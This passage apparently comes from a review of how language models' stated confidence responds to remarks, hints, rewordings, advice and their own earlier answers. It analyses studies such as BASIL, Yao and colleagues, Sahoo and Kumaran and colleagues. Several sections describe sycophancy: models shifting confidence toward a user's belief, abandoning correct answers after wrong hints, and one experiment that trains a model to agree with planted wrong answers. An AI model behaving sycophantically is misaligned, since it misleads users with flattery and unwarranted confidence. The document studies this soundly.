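The published comparison does not report answer probabilities for the prompts with remarks. The remark came before both the answer and the confidence score, so it could have changed both. The lower correlations show that stated confidence tracked answer probability less well when a remark was present. They do not show that answer probability stayed the same while stated confidence changed, so they are not a test of conditional independence. The comparison also omits the spread of the scores, which would help to distinguish a loss of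 tracking from scores rising and bunching near the top of the scale.

The fall in correlation also varied widely across the 24 model-task pairs (three models, eight tasks). The reported test statistics imply that the change after praise had a standard deviation of about 0.27, twice the average fall of 0.136. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, the correlation would have risen in about three in ten pairs after praise, and in about a quarter after either criticism or nonsense.

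Prompt tuning may also explain part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues had earlier searched for a prompt format that gave good accuracy and a high correlation, using three of the same eight tasks and two of the same three models. They probably used that format in the cue experiment. If so, the condition without a remark had an advantage, because they had tuned the format only for that condition, and any change to the prompt could lower the correlation. Tuning can't easily explain the whole drop, because the softmax instruction also changed the prompt, yet the correlation fell by only 0.043, which was not statistically significant.

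That instruction did not make stated confidence follow answer probability any better. But base models are not trained to follow instructions and may have treated the sentence as more text to continue, so the result does not establish that they lack access to their own output probabilities. Testing the same instruction on an instruction-tuned model would be more informative.

### Example scores

Base models need examples that show the format of a reply. Zhang and colleagues gave them two worked questions, each with an answer and a confidence score, and varied the scores. An example score of 5 for a question about film titles should not affect how sure the model is about the next question.

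The example scores still affected the scores that the models gave. When both examples had the same score, the models' scores clustered together and correlated less with answer probability. A very high example score pushed the models' scores up, often to between 8 and 10, which also left little variation. Examples with close but different scores tended to work best, and the researchers chose 5 and 6 for one prompt and 4 and 5 for the other. For instruction-tuned models, they used a single example score of 2. The search covered three models and three tasks, so the best values may well differ for others.

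This is the study's clearest case of stated confidence depending on something other than the question and the answer, but it is also a relatively benign one. A person rating a wine from 0 to 10 might reasonably look at earlier ratings to see how others use the scale. Likewise, a model could have a stable internal signal and use the examples to decide which numbers to report it in. That would violate conditional independence but leave the signal unchanged. This explanation would be harder to apply if an example changed the order of the scores. The examples also affected accuracy, so they must have influenced some of the answers.

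### Asking for confidence can change the answer probability

The request for confidence is itself extra wording, and in these prompts the model reads it before answering. Zhang and colleagues removed the request, along with the example scores, and ran all the models again. Mean answer probabilities compare as follows:

| Models and prompt | With the request | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, first prompt | 0.569 | 0.617 |
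| Base models, second prompt | 0.596 | 0.617 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.875 | 0.881 |

Both differences for base models are highly significant, but the one for instruction-tuned models is not. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three comparisons, but the base models spread their probability more widely over the options when the prompt mentioned confidence. The request and the example scores were removed together, so either could be responsible. Middling scores such as 5 and 6 might, for instance, make the preceding answers look doubtful and lead the model to continue with similarly doubtful answers.

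With the first prompt, the request lowered the average answer probability of base models by 4.8 percentage points. Praise, the remark with the largest effect, raised stated confidence by the equivalent of 3.8 points. Wording unrelated to the question can evidently change answer probability in these models by at least as much as the remarks changed stated confidence, so we can't assume that the unreported answer probabilities stayed the same when the remarks were added.

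Instruction-tuned models showed no effect, but this probably does not hold for free text. Kim and Kang found that asking such models for a probability raised the sequence likelihood of short answers.

### The lossy-channel reading

Zhang and colleagues interpret their results by describing stated confidence as a lossy channel, a term from communication for a channel whose receiver cannot fully recover what the sender put in. A model that states 9 for every answer with a probability between 0.6 and 0.95 discards all the differences within that range. If it uses more of the scale, its stated confidence can preserve more of the answers' original ranking by probability. The numbers may still all be too high, and so badly calibrated.

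The researchers support this with regressions over 363 combinations of model, task and prompt. A wider spread of stated scores went with both a higher correlation between stated confidence and answer probability and a larger gap between the two. The association with the gap was much stronger. Successive model versions fit the same pattern. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the standard deviation of the 14-billion-parameter base model's scores fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points, and the family's average correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22.

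The study concludes that the distributions of the two kinds of score explain most of the pattern, while family, version and size matter less. This is well supported for the distance between the numbers but less well supported for the correlation, because model size had the same standardized coefficient as the spread of stated scores (0.194 each), and some of the differences between tasks were as large. The analysis is also correlational. If a model has a better internal signal, its scores might both vary more and track its probabilities better, in which case widening the spread artificially would not help.

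A small test with GPT-4.1 nano, a closed model from OpenAI, illustrates how stated confidence can be useful even when it loses some information. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each question and combined them by voting. Simple majority voting was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three confidence levels raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. The finer scale apparently carried more usable information, but the researchers tested only one model here and present the result only as an illustration.

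The lossy-channel reading describes how much information reaches the stated number, but doesn't specify how the model produces that number. A model could read out its answer probability directly and still lose information by rounding it coarsely under a fixed rule. It could also lose information by mixing an internal signal with the tone of the conversation. The effect of the remarks is better explained by the second process, if they changed answer probability too little, or in the wrong way, to account for the weaker tracking.

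### Rewordings that change little

Other studies have found stated confidence to be quite stable. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 100 factual questions twice, once telling them to rate their confidence in the answer between 0 and 1 and once telling them to accompany the answer with a confidence score in the same range. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and at 0.84 and 0.86 when the models could search the web.

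These models are much more capable than those in the cue experiment, but the test was much milder because the two requests were nearly identical. A correlation would also miss any shift that applied equally to all the questions. Without a repeat of the same wording, it is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the wording and how much from ordinary variation between runs.

Switching on web search, a larger change of context, did affect the same models. In Kale's test, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.10 to 0.17. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rose from 0.08 to 0.21. Kale attributes this to inflated confidence, but that can't be the full explanation if the figures cover the same questions. At 90.7% accuracy, GPT-5 would have had an error of only 0.093 even if it had stated 100% every time. Search results are also evidence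 about the answer, so a change in confidence after a search would not count against direct readout.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured stability across ten wordings of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, most of them open, and four sets of factual questions. Their robustness score starts from the standard deviation of the confidence values that one question receives under the different wordings. They average this over questions and subtract it from 1:

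$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{SD}_i .$$

If a model states 90%, 90% and 95% for the same answer under three wordings, the standard deviation is 0.024 and the robustness for that question is 0.976. The researchers left out any wording that changed the meaning of the answer. Depending on the dataset, 64% to 88% of the wordings remained, and these presumably include most of the answers the models were already sure of.

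Stated confidence did very well on this measure. The table gives the range over the four datasets and a sensitivity score. To calculate sensitivity, Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much more the confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

| Confidence measure | Robustness to rewording | Sensitivity to a different answer |
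|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.98–0.99 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.94–0.95 | 0.16–0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.93–0.95 | 0.18–0.28 |

Stated confidence varied by only one or two percentage points across rewordings, while the likelihood of equivalent answers varied by five or six. In one case, a Qwen model gave the correct answer, "the anode", for all ten rewordings. Its stated confidence was 0.95 each time, but its sequence likelihood ranged from 0.72 to 1.00 and its P(True) flipped between 0 and 1.

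Stated confidence may well be stable under rewording because it barely responds to anything, including the answer itself. A model that states 95% for everything would have perfect robustness, and the low sensitivity of stated confidence suggests that the tested models came fairly close to doing that. They stated nearly the same confidence even when they gave a different answer to the same question. The sensitivity of P(True) was 0.116 higher when one of the two answers was right and the other wrong than when both were right or both wrong. For stated confidence, the difference was 0.006.

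Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested whether the gap between stated confidence and answer probability survives rewording. In their main analysis, five instruction-tuned models (3 to 8 billion parameters) each answered 500 questions per dataset under five prompts. After each answer, the researchers asked for the model's confidence, once as a decimal and once as a percentage. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with up to ten options per question, the models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, and their stated decimals were on average 25 to 60 points higher than their answer probabilities.

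The gap had the same direction in all five models when they gave percentages. Its size changed by about two points or less in three of them and grew from 47 to 55 points in Phi-4-mini. In Llama-3.2-3B it shrank from 60 to 37 points, but the 37 comes from only one of the prompts. On easier tasks, stated confidence was often no worse calibrated than answer probability. The large gap appeared where the models' probabilities were spread over many options but their stated confidence stayed high.

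On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for all of its answers under one prompt but for only 21% under another. The second prompt included an instruction to answer with only the letter of the correct option, and perhaps the model was still following it when asked for its confidence. Asking for a percentage raised the share to 78%. Missing numbers can distort a cue experiment, because a remark that changes which answers come with a readable number will change the average even if no individual number changes.

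Karmakar and Chatterjee also compared two measures of answer probability, the raw probability of the chosen letter and its share of the total probability for the valid options. The choice of measure changed calibration error by 0.149 on average. It matters particularly for insults, because an insult might make a chat model more likely to open with an apology, which would lower the raw probability of every letter without changing their shares.

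Prompts written to mislead a model can also change its stated confidence, and often its answer, but they test security more than the effects of ordinary framing.

### How the results fit together

The apparent conflict is partly one of metrics. Kale correlated stated confidence under one wording with stated confidence under another. Zhang and colleagues correlated stated confidence with answer probability. The first correlation can be high while the second changes a great deal. If stated scores correlate with answer probability at $r$ without a remark, and the scores with and without the remark correlate with each other at $\rho$, then the correlation between the new scores and the same answer probabilities can lie anywhere in the range

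$$r\rho \pm \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-\rho^2)} .$$

With $r = 0.266$, as in the cue experiment, and $\rho = 0.86$, about what Kale found, the range runs from −0.26 to 0.72. A fall to 0.13 is well within it. Stated confidence is so weakly correlated with answer probability to begin with that a modest reshuffling of the scores can remove much of the correlation.

The robustness scores are also compatible with the shifts after remarks. With two prompts, the standard deviation is half the difference between the two values. If praise had raised every score by the observed average of 3.8 points out of 100, robustness would have been 0.98. The same calculation gives 0.99 for criticism and nonsense. Xia and colleagues report the same values for harmless rewordings. Individual scores may have moved by more than the average, in both directions, so actual robustness could be lower. Still, the same change can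 look like high stability in one study and a worrying sensitivity to tone in another.

The models and the cues differ as well. The sentences about toasters and genius were given to what appear to be base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It is hard to say what confidence score should come next in a document that opens with an insult, followed by two solved puzzles. Instruction-tuned models have learned to treat remarks as coming from a user, which could make them ignore nonsense more reliably or respond more to praise and blame. The paraphrase studies tested instruction-tuned models but kept the meaning of the prompt the same, so they don't show whether either happens.

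The evidence here on the larger commercial models comes from two nearly identical requests and 100 questions. None of these studies reports whether tone changes a model's stated confidence when the probability it assigns to its answer stays the same. To test this, an experiment could record both numbers for instruction-tuned models on every question, once with a remark and once with a neutral sentence of the same length.

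## Suggested answers: when a hint names an option before the model replies

Unlike an irrelevant remark, a hint such as "I think the answer is Sydney" may give a model evidence about the capital of Australia, because users are often right. A model that ignored every suggestion would lose useful information. A change in confidence after a hint therefore does not by itself show undue influence. Whether the change is reasonable depends on how reliable the source is and how far the confidence moves.

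### How much a hint should count

Suppose that Sydney and Canberra are the only options, that a model has 0.75 confidence in Canberra, and that a user who gets 70% of such questions right names Sydney. This user would name Sydney with probability 0.30 if the answer were Canberra and 0.70 if it were Sydney. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives a new confidence in Canberra of

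$$\frac{0.75\times 0.30}{0.75\times 0.30+0.25\times 0.70}=\frac{0.225}{0.400}=0.5625.$$

If the user names Canberra instead, the same calculation gives 0.525/0.600 = 0.875.

Disagreement lowers the model's confidence by 18.75 percentage points and agreement raises it by 12.5, although both are equally strong evidence. In log-odds, the model starts at ln 3 ≈ 1.10 (75%), and the user's opinion moves it by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 in either direction, to 0.25 (56.25%) or 1.95 (87.5%). A study that measures changes in percentage points can therefore find a larger reaction to disagreement than to agreement even if the model weighs both correctly.

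With two options, the model should switch to the suggested answer whenever the source's reliability exceeds the model's own confidence. If the user were right 80% of the time, confidence in Canberra should fall to 0.43. Giving up a correct answer after a wrong hint can therefore be reasonable, and a count of changed answers doesn't show whether a given change was.

A hint from a source of a given accuracy is stronger evidence when the question has more options. With four options, a source that is right 70% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly names any particular wrong option only 10% of the time. Its hint should therefore raise the log-odds of the named option relative to the model's answer by ln 7 ≈ 1.95. A hint from a source that is right only 5% of the time should lower those log-odds by about 1.85.

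These figures assume that the source's mistakes are independent of the model's. A user who repeats an article from the model's training data adds little new evidence. Real prompts rarely state how reliable the source is, so researchers usually compare sources with one another rather than with an exact figure.

We also can't use Bayes' rule to determine where stated confidence comes from. A hint could move a model's answer probability much further than Bayes' rule justifies, and the model could still derive its stated confidence directly from that probability, as long as both moved too far together.

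### The same belief from the user and from someone else

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user more than the evidence warrants. To separate it from ordinary learning, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a prompt. One contained no opinion, one stated that a person with a common first name believed an outcome would occur, and one attributed that belief to the user with the words "I believe". Nothing in the prompts suggested that the user knew more than the named person.

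The tasks were to predict how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The models stated the probability of an outcome as a percentage, which is close to stated confidence but concerns a claim in the prompt, not an answer the model has just given. With a single request per question, the average shifts towards the suggested outcome, in log-odds, were as follows:

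| Model | From no opinion to a third party's belief | From a third party's belief to the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All six models gave a belief significantly more weight when it came from the user than when it came from someone else, but the size of the difference varied widely. Starting from 50%, the extra shift would take Llama 3.2 1B to 76% and GPT-4o mini to 52%. The two Llama models hardly responded to the third party's belief, so they can't have been treating opinions in general as evidence. For GPT-4o mini, about four fifths of the total shift also appeared when the belief was a third party's, and a study without that condition would have counted all of it as sycophancy.

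The results also depended on how the models were asked. When Atwell and colleagues asked for each percentage five times, with some randomness in the replies, the extra weight that Llama 3.2 1B gave the user fell from 1.16 to 0.35. With Llama 3.2 3B, changing "believe" to "pretty sure" roughly doubled the total shift. A larger shift is defensible here, since a more confident source may be a better one.

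The researchers then checked the models against Bayes' rule. They asked each one for the probability of the outcome before any evidence, the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurs and if it doesn't, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. The first three numbers determine what the last should be. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the stated percentages differed from this value by a root mean square of 20 to 45 points, depending on the model. A third way of asking, which had the model say how many times out of ten it would call the claim true, increased the error in five of the six models.

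Adding the user's belief changed the error by at most six points, upwards in some models and downwards in others, so most of the incoherence evidently had other causes. The error rose where a model had already moved too far and usually fell where it hadn't moved far enough. The rise follows arithmetically, because the researchers counted only cases in which the estimate went up, and raising an estimate that is already too high increases its error. They also kept the same target value after adding the user's belief to the prompt, which assumes that the belief carries no information. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the reason for including a third party.

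Training can change how much weight a model gives a belief depending on who holds it. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own estimates that came closest to Bayes' rule, using the same target whether or not the prompt contained a belief. The extra weight on the user's belief fell to 0.12, but the shift after a third party's belief rose from about zero to 0.66. The model treated the two sources more alike, largely because it gave more weight to the third party.

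### How far a suggestion moves the answer probability

*BASIL* contains no token probabilities, so its shifts in stated percentages could follow shifts in the models' output scores, which do occur and can be large. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and read the logits of the option letters where the answer begins. They used 40 such sentences, four datasets and 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

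Their main measure is the push. Take the lead of the model's own answer over the option that the hint will name, in log-probability, and subtract the lead that remains once the hint is in the prompt:

$$\text{push}=\ln\frac{p(\text{own})}{p(\text{named})}-\ln\frac{p(\text{own}\mid\text{hint})}{p(\text{named}\mid\text{hint})}.$$

If Canberra's logit is 3 higher than Sydney's, Canberra is about 20 times as likely to be the answer. A hint that narrows this gap by 2 makes Canberra only 2.7 times as likely. If these were the only two options, Canberra's probability would fall from 0.95 to 0.73. A hint that shifts the gap by more than 3 would change the answer to Sydney.

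Merely mentioning an option had a considerable effect. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" is true and doesn't endorse B, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. It had a third to three quarters of the effect of the strongest sentence, in which the user insisted on B. Much of what looks like deference to a person may therefore come from the letter appearing in the prompt.

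Some prompts attributed the suggestion to a stranger, or to the user, who gets "these things wrong almost every time". Taken literally, this should make the named option less likely, but no suggestion pushed the answer away from the option it named, in any model or on any dataset. In the base models, an unreliable stranger's claim had about the same effect as a bare mention of the option. Later training made models discount such a source, but only slightly. A model might read the user's claim to be always wrong as modesty, but that doesn't explain the result for the stranger.

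Yao and colleagues also followed each model family from the base model through supervised fine-tuning on good replies and, often, preference optimization on comparisons of better and worse ones. The base models already ranked sources in much the same way as the later versions, although many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference optimization because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. In each family and dataset, the researchers compared ten pairs of suggestions, such as a professor's statement and an unreliable stranger's. The base model and the released model agreed on which suggestion had more influence in 196 of 200 cases.

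When the hint came before the answer, later training mainly changed the size of the effects. In base models, the effects of the strongest and weakest suggestions differed by only a logit or two. In the released OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, a claim by a professor or the user pushed the model two to four logits further than a bare mention did. The Llama 3.1 family stayed close to its base model. Later training mattered much more when the same sentence came after the model had answered.

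Later training also made the models more confident in their answers before any hint. The chosen option's lead over the runner-up grew two- to twentyfold, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets. The released models therefore changed fewer answers than their base models, although the hints pushed them at least as hard. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, models that had been through supervised fine-tuning or later stages still changed 12% to 52% of the answers they had got right without a hint when they were given "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong letter. The larger leads also complicate comparisons with stated confidence, because when a model is nearly certain, even a strong push barely changes the answer probability.

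The effect was similar in size in larger Llama and Qwen models, up to 72 billion parameters. But all the models answered with a letter without reasoning first, and the study did not measure stated confidence. It does show that a hint changes the answer probability, unlike cues that do not change it. Both direct readout and cue-based reconstruction predict that stated confidence will change after "I think the answer is B". A wrong answer can even end up with a higher probability than the answer it replaced. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversational question answering, cites work on persuasion in which sequence likelihood rose as a model switched to a wrong answer.

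### Training a model to agree

Training a model to yield to wrong suggestions might distort its probabilities even when no one is suggesting an answer. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested for this in Qwen3-8B. Sahoo used reinforcement learning that gave the model 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident language. For comparison, Sahoo trained another copy on ordinary trivia with correct answers.

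On 1,000 MMLU questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer probabilities was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the copy trained on trivia and 0.103 for the copy trained to agree. The ECE of the copy trained to agree does not differ significantly from either of the others (p = 0.38 and 0.41), so these results do not show the "collapse" in the paper's title. After a standard statistical correction, the copy trained to agree had a lower ECE (0.042) than the original (0.060), but a slightly higher one than the trivia copy (0.037).

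The experiment doesn't show that such training is harmless, either. The confidence intervals are wide, and Sahoo notes that Qwen3-8B resisted the planted answers in two of three trial prompts before training began, which may have weakened the treatment's effect. The reward for confident language might have affected stated confidence most, but the study measured only the probabilities of the option letters.

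### When asking about a claim lends it credence

The effect of a bare mention is a problem for P(True), because the researcher has to name an answer to ask whether it is true. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give the example of a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. It might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also to the claim that he was born in 1990. They call this suggestibility and propose that it causes much of the overconfidence in models' self-assessments. They use "verbalized confidence" to mean either a written number or P(True), and most of their experiments use P(True).

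They tested the idea on Qwen3-8B with 1,000 trivia questions. For each question, the model produced ten candidate answers and then judged each one in a separate prompt. If only one candidate can be correct, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. The totals often exceeded 1 and tended to be higher for questions the model had answered wrongly. But many of the wrongly answered questions had totals near 0, so the model sometimes rejected every candidate.

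This fits the hypothesis but does not isolate the cause. A general tendency to answer "yes" would also inflate the totals, and no condition measured the model's confidence in a claim without stating the claim. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also point out that the behaviour may not be strictly irrational. If people usually ask about plausible claims, being asked about a claim is weak evidence that it is true.

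Their remedy starts from a simple model of the bias. Suppose that the reported confidence in a claim $c$ is an underlying confidence $q(c)$ multiplied by a factor $\beta$, and that $\beta$ is the same for all competing answers to a question. The underlying confidences must add up to 1, so the reported ones add up to $\beta$:

$$\sum_c \text{P(True)}(c)=\beta\sum_c q(c)=\beta .$$

Dividing a reported confidence by the total therefore recovers $q(c)$. In practice the procedure works as follows:

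1. The model answers the question and then generates alternative answers, called distractors. Where possible, the researchers use beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations instead of just one.
2. The model judges its own answer and each distractor in separate prompts. If it saw them all together, it could make the numbers add up to 1 by simple arithmetic.
3. A smaller language model checks which answers mean the same and which contradict each other. Duplicates share one vote, and a distractor that is compatible with the original answer counts for little.
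4. The researchers add up the weighted confidences and divide the confidence in the original answer by the total. If the total is below 1, they leave that confidence as it was.

Suppose the model answers "1980" with a P(True) of 0.9. It gives 0.5 to "1985", and 0.6 each to "1990" and "the year 1990". The last two are duplicates, so each counts half, and the total is 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.0. The normalised confidence is 0.9/2.0 = 0.45. The full method, DINCO, averages this with the share of sampled answers that agree with the original. If three of five samples say 1980, the final figure is (0.45 + 0.60)/2 = 0.525.

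For Qwen3-8B on trivia, normalisation lowered ECE from 0.240 to 0.171, and averaging in the samples lowered it to 0.097. AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.853 and then 0.879. Shrinking inflated numbers can lower ECE by itself, but the rise in AUROC means the totals must have carried information about which answers were wrong. Without the check for duplicates, normalisation raised ECE to 0.358.

The method did less well with written numbers. On difficult factual questions, normalised stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.607 for GPT-4.1 and 0.595 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.729 and 0.662 for normalised P(True). If models write much the same high number for every candidate, normalising those numbers does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

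The underlying confidence $q$ is an assumption that makes the algebra work, and better calibration doesn't prove that a model contains such a quantity. But the results do undermine the use of P(True) as a neutral measure of what a model believes, because a hint can change it, and the question used to elicit it quite possibly can too.

### Confidence as clues accumulate

None of the experiments described so far recorded both stated confidence and answer probability under the same misleading hint. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*. They measured stated confidence and P(True) for the same answers as a conversation went on, but their hints were true. In one game, GUESS, the model learns facts about a city one by one (it is in Asia, inland, tropical) and guesses the city after each. Its confidence should rise as the clues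 rule out other cities.

To measure calibration over a conversation, the researchers sort guesses by the share of the clues revealed so far. InfoECE is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over these $B$ levels:

$$\text{InfoECE}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\right| .$$

If a model averages 80% confidence but 30% accuracy halfway through, that level contributes a gap of 0.50. Ordinary ECE groups guesses by confidence rather than by level. In InfoECE, overconfidence and underconfidence within a level cancel out, so a low score doesn't mean the model can tell its good guesses from its bad ones.

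The four models, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, did poorly on this measure. Across four datasets, the InfoECE of stated confidence under a plain prompt ranged from 0.39 to 0.75. Zhang, Yang and colleagues proposed an alternative, P(Sufficient), which is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether the clues so far establish its guess as the only correct answer. If a model correctly guesses Bogor while several other inland cities in Southeast Asia still fit the clues, P(Sufficient) should be low. P(Sufficient) had a lower InfoECE than stated confidence in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, and its InfoECE was only 0.05 for the larger Llama model on GUESS. Part of the advantage is probably that P(Sufficient) gives lower numbers in a game where that model guesses correctly only 19% of the time.

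The researchers also replaced the latest clue with an empty exchange, in which the question "Is this a valid hint?" received the reply "Yes". This adds a turn but no information about the city. Average confidence on GUESS changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Stated, empty exchange | P(True), empty exchange | Stated, real clue | P(True), real clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
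| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.7 | +11.8 | −0.2 | +9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +2.4 | 0.0 | +12.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.1 | −3.8 | −9.3 | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −3.3 | +14.6 | +6.4 | +29.3 |

P(True), which comes from logits, rose sharply after the empty exchange in two of the models, while stated confidence barely moved. P(Sufficient) usually fell after an empty exchange, as it should. But in Qwen2.5 72B it dropped by 12 points after an empty exchange and by 13 after a real clue, so it did not distinguish the two. P(Sufficient) also depended heavily on format. In Qwen2.5 7B, it fell from 63% to 13% when the model read the clues of another guessing game, 20Q, as a summary in one prompt instead of a dialogue.

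The two self-assessments diverged most clearly in Qwen2.5 7B. After a real clue, its stated confidence fell by 9 points while its P(True) rose by 10. Two ways of asking the same model about the same guesses can therefore give conflicting results on whether a clue helped. These figures are averages, and the model could change its guess between turns, so a fixed rule might still link the two measures. P(True) is also the model's assessment of an answer, not the probability of producing it, so the results don't show which measure, if either, followed the answer probability.

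## The model's own earlier answer as a cue

When a user asks a model how sure it is, the conversation usually contains the answer the model has just given. The model reads that answer as part of its context, much as it reads a hint, and might become more confident in "Canberra" partly because the word appears in its earlier reply. This is hard to test on people, because an experimenter can't make them forget what they have just said. With a language model, the experimenter can delete the answer from the text. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this method in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* to measure how a model's first answer affects its second.

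### Showing and hiding the first answer

In their main experiment, Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The wrong option was 50% above or below the true latitude, which made the task hard enough that the model got about three quarters of such questions right.

A second prompt then repeated the question. In half of the conditions it also showed the model's first answer ("My answer is b"), and in the other half "xx" replaced the letter. The user's message then described an adviser, supposedly another language model, with an accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer or chose the other option, or "xx" replaced its answer too. The model then gave a final answer, which could differ from its first. Each question was tested in all 36 combinations of whether the first answer was shown,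 what the adviser said and how accurate the adviser was said to be.

The researchers in this study measured confidence as the answer probability, calculated from the logits of the two option letters after dividing them by a temperature of 3.3. If the logits are 4 and 1, the leading option has a probability of 0.95 before this scaling and 0.71 after it. The researchers chose 3.3 because it brought the probabilities closest to the model's accuracy on 40,000 separate questions, with a remaining expected calibration error of 0.09. They always tracked the probability of the option the model chose first, even when it later switched. No model wrote down how confident it was, so "overconfidence" and "underconfidence" in the paper's title refer to answer probability, and the results are not direct evidence about stated confidence.

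Averaged over trials with and without advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. The comparison is cleanest in the trials where the adviser's answer was hidden, because the second prompt then contained no new information about the city. In those trials, the model never changed an answer it could see, but changed about 12% of those it could not see (calculated from the published averages). Its average confidence in the first answer barely changed when that answer was hidden and rose by 0.21 when it was visible.

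Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* also reports that models may favour their initial choices when evaluating options. It covers 19 models and uses tasks adapted from studies of people.

### Advice from a fictitious adviser

The model reacted much more strongly to disagreement than to agreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence by 2.58 times as much, on average, as Bayes' rule would warrant, while supporting advice raised it by 1.10 times the warranted amount. If the model is 0.80 confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.63. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 0.37, and the model would switch answers.

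This asymmetry remains when confidence is measured in log-odds instead of percentage points. If the model had overweighted both kinds of advice equally on that scale, by enough to produce the fall from 0.80 to 0.37, agreement would have raised its confidence by 1.6 times the warranted amount.

The points at which the model switched are easier to interpret than these ratios, which have no value when the adviser's accuracy is 50% and the warranted change is zero. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched at much higher levels of confidence than Bayes' rule allows:

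| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Switched half the time at a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The prompt included a reminder that an adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-option question does no better than chance, but the model still gave up about half of the answers in which it had 0.77 confidence. Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning an option pushes a model towards it. This may explain some of the effect but can't explain all of it, because supporting advice also mentions an option and had little excess effect.

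When the model could see its first answer, it changed its mind after opposing advice 39.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% when it couldn't. The two biases pull in opposite directions, so they can partly cancel. The following table gives the average difference between a model's final confidence in its first answer and the value that Bayes' rule implies:

| Model | No advice, answer hidden | No advice, answer visible | Opposing advice, answer hidden | Opposing advice, answer visible |
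|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.00 | +0.21 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.08 | +0.14 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | +0.14 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

Gemma 3 27B looks almost ideal in the last column only because it gave too much weight to both its own answer and the adviser's. The adviser's answer influenced GPT-4o more than its own did. After opposing advice, GPT-4o changed 83.8% of its answers when its original answers were visible, only slightly fewer than the 87.9% it changed when they were hidden.

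GPT-4o's confidence also fell by 0.15 when it saw the question again with both answers masked. Some of this drop may come from scoring the option under a new prompt, as in Kim and Kang's free-text results. The masked prompt also invited the model to change its answer, which it might treat as a sign of doubt. Compared with the masked prompt, seeing its own answer raised GPT-4o's confidence by 0.29.

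The researchers had no logits for o1-preview, so they could only count how often it changed its answer, using 150 questions per condition. It changed 42.6% of its answers when they were hidden and 18.1% when they were visible. A small DeepSeek model performed near chance on latitude questions, so the researchers gave it a divisibility task instead. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%), which suggests that it could not use the advice.

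The effects also appeared outside geography. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B four-option trivia questions from SimpleQA and fitted a statistical model to its confidence and changes of answer. Gemma got 40.5% of the questions right. The version of the statistical model that predicted best had a term for whether the first answer was visible and separate weights for opposing and supporting advice. The same fitted model closely predicted Gemma's behaviour on multiple-choice arithmetic problems.

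### Why a visible answer raises confidence

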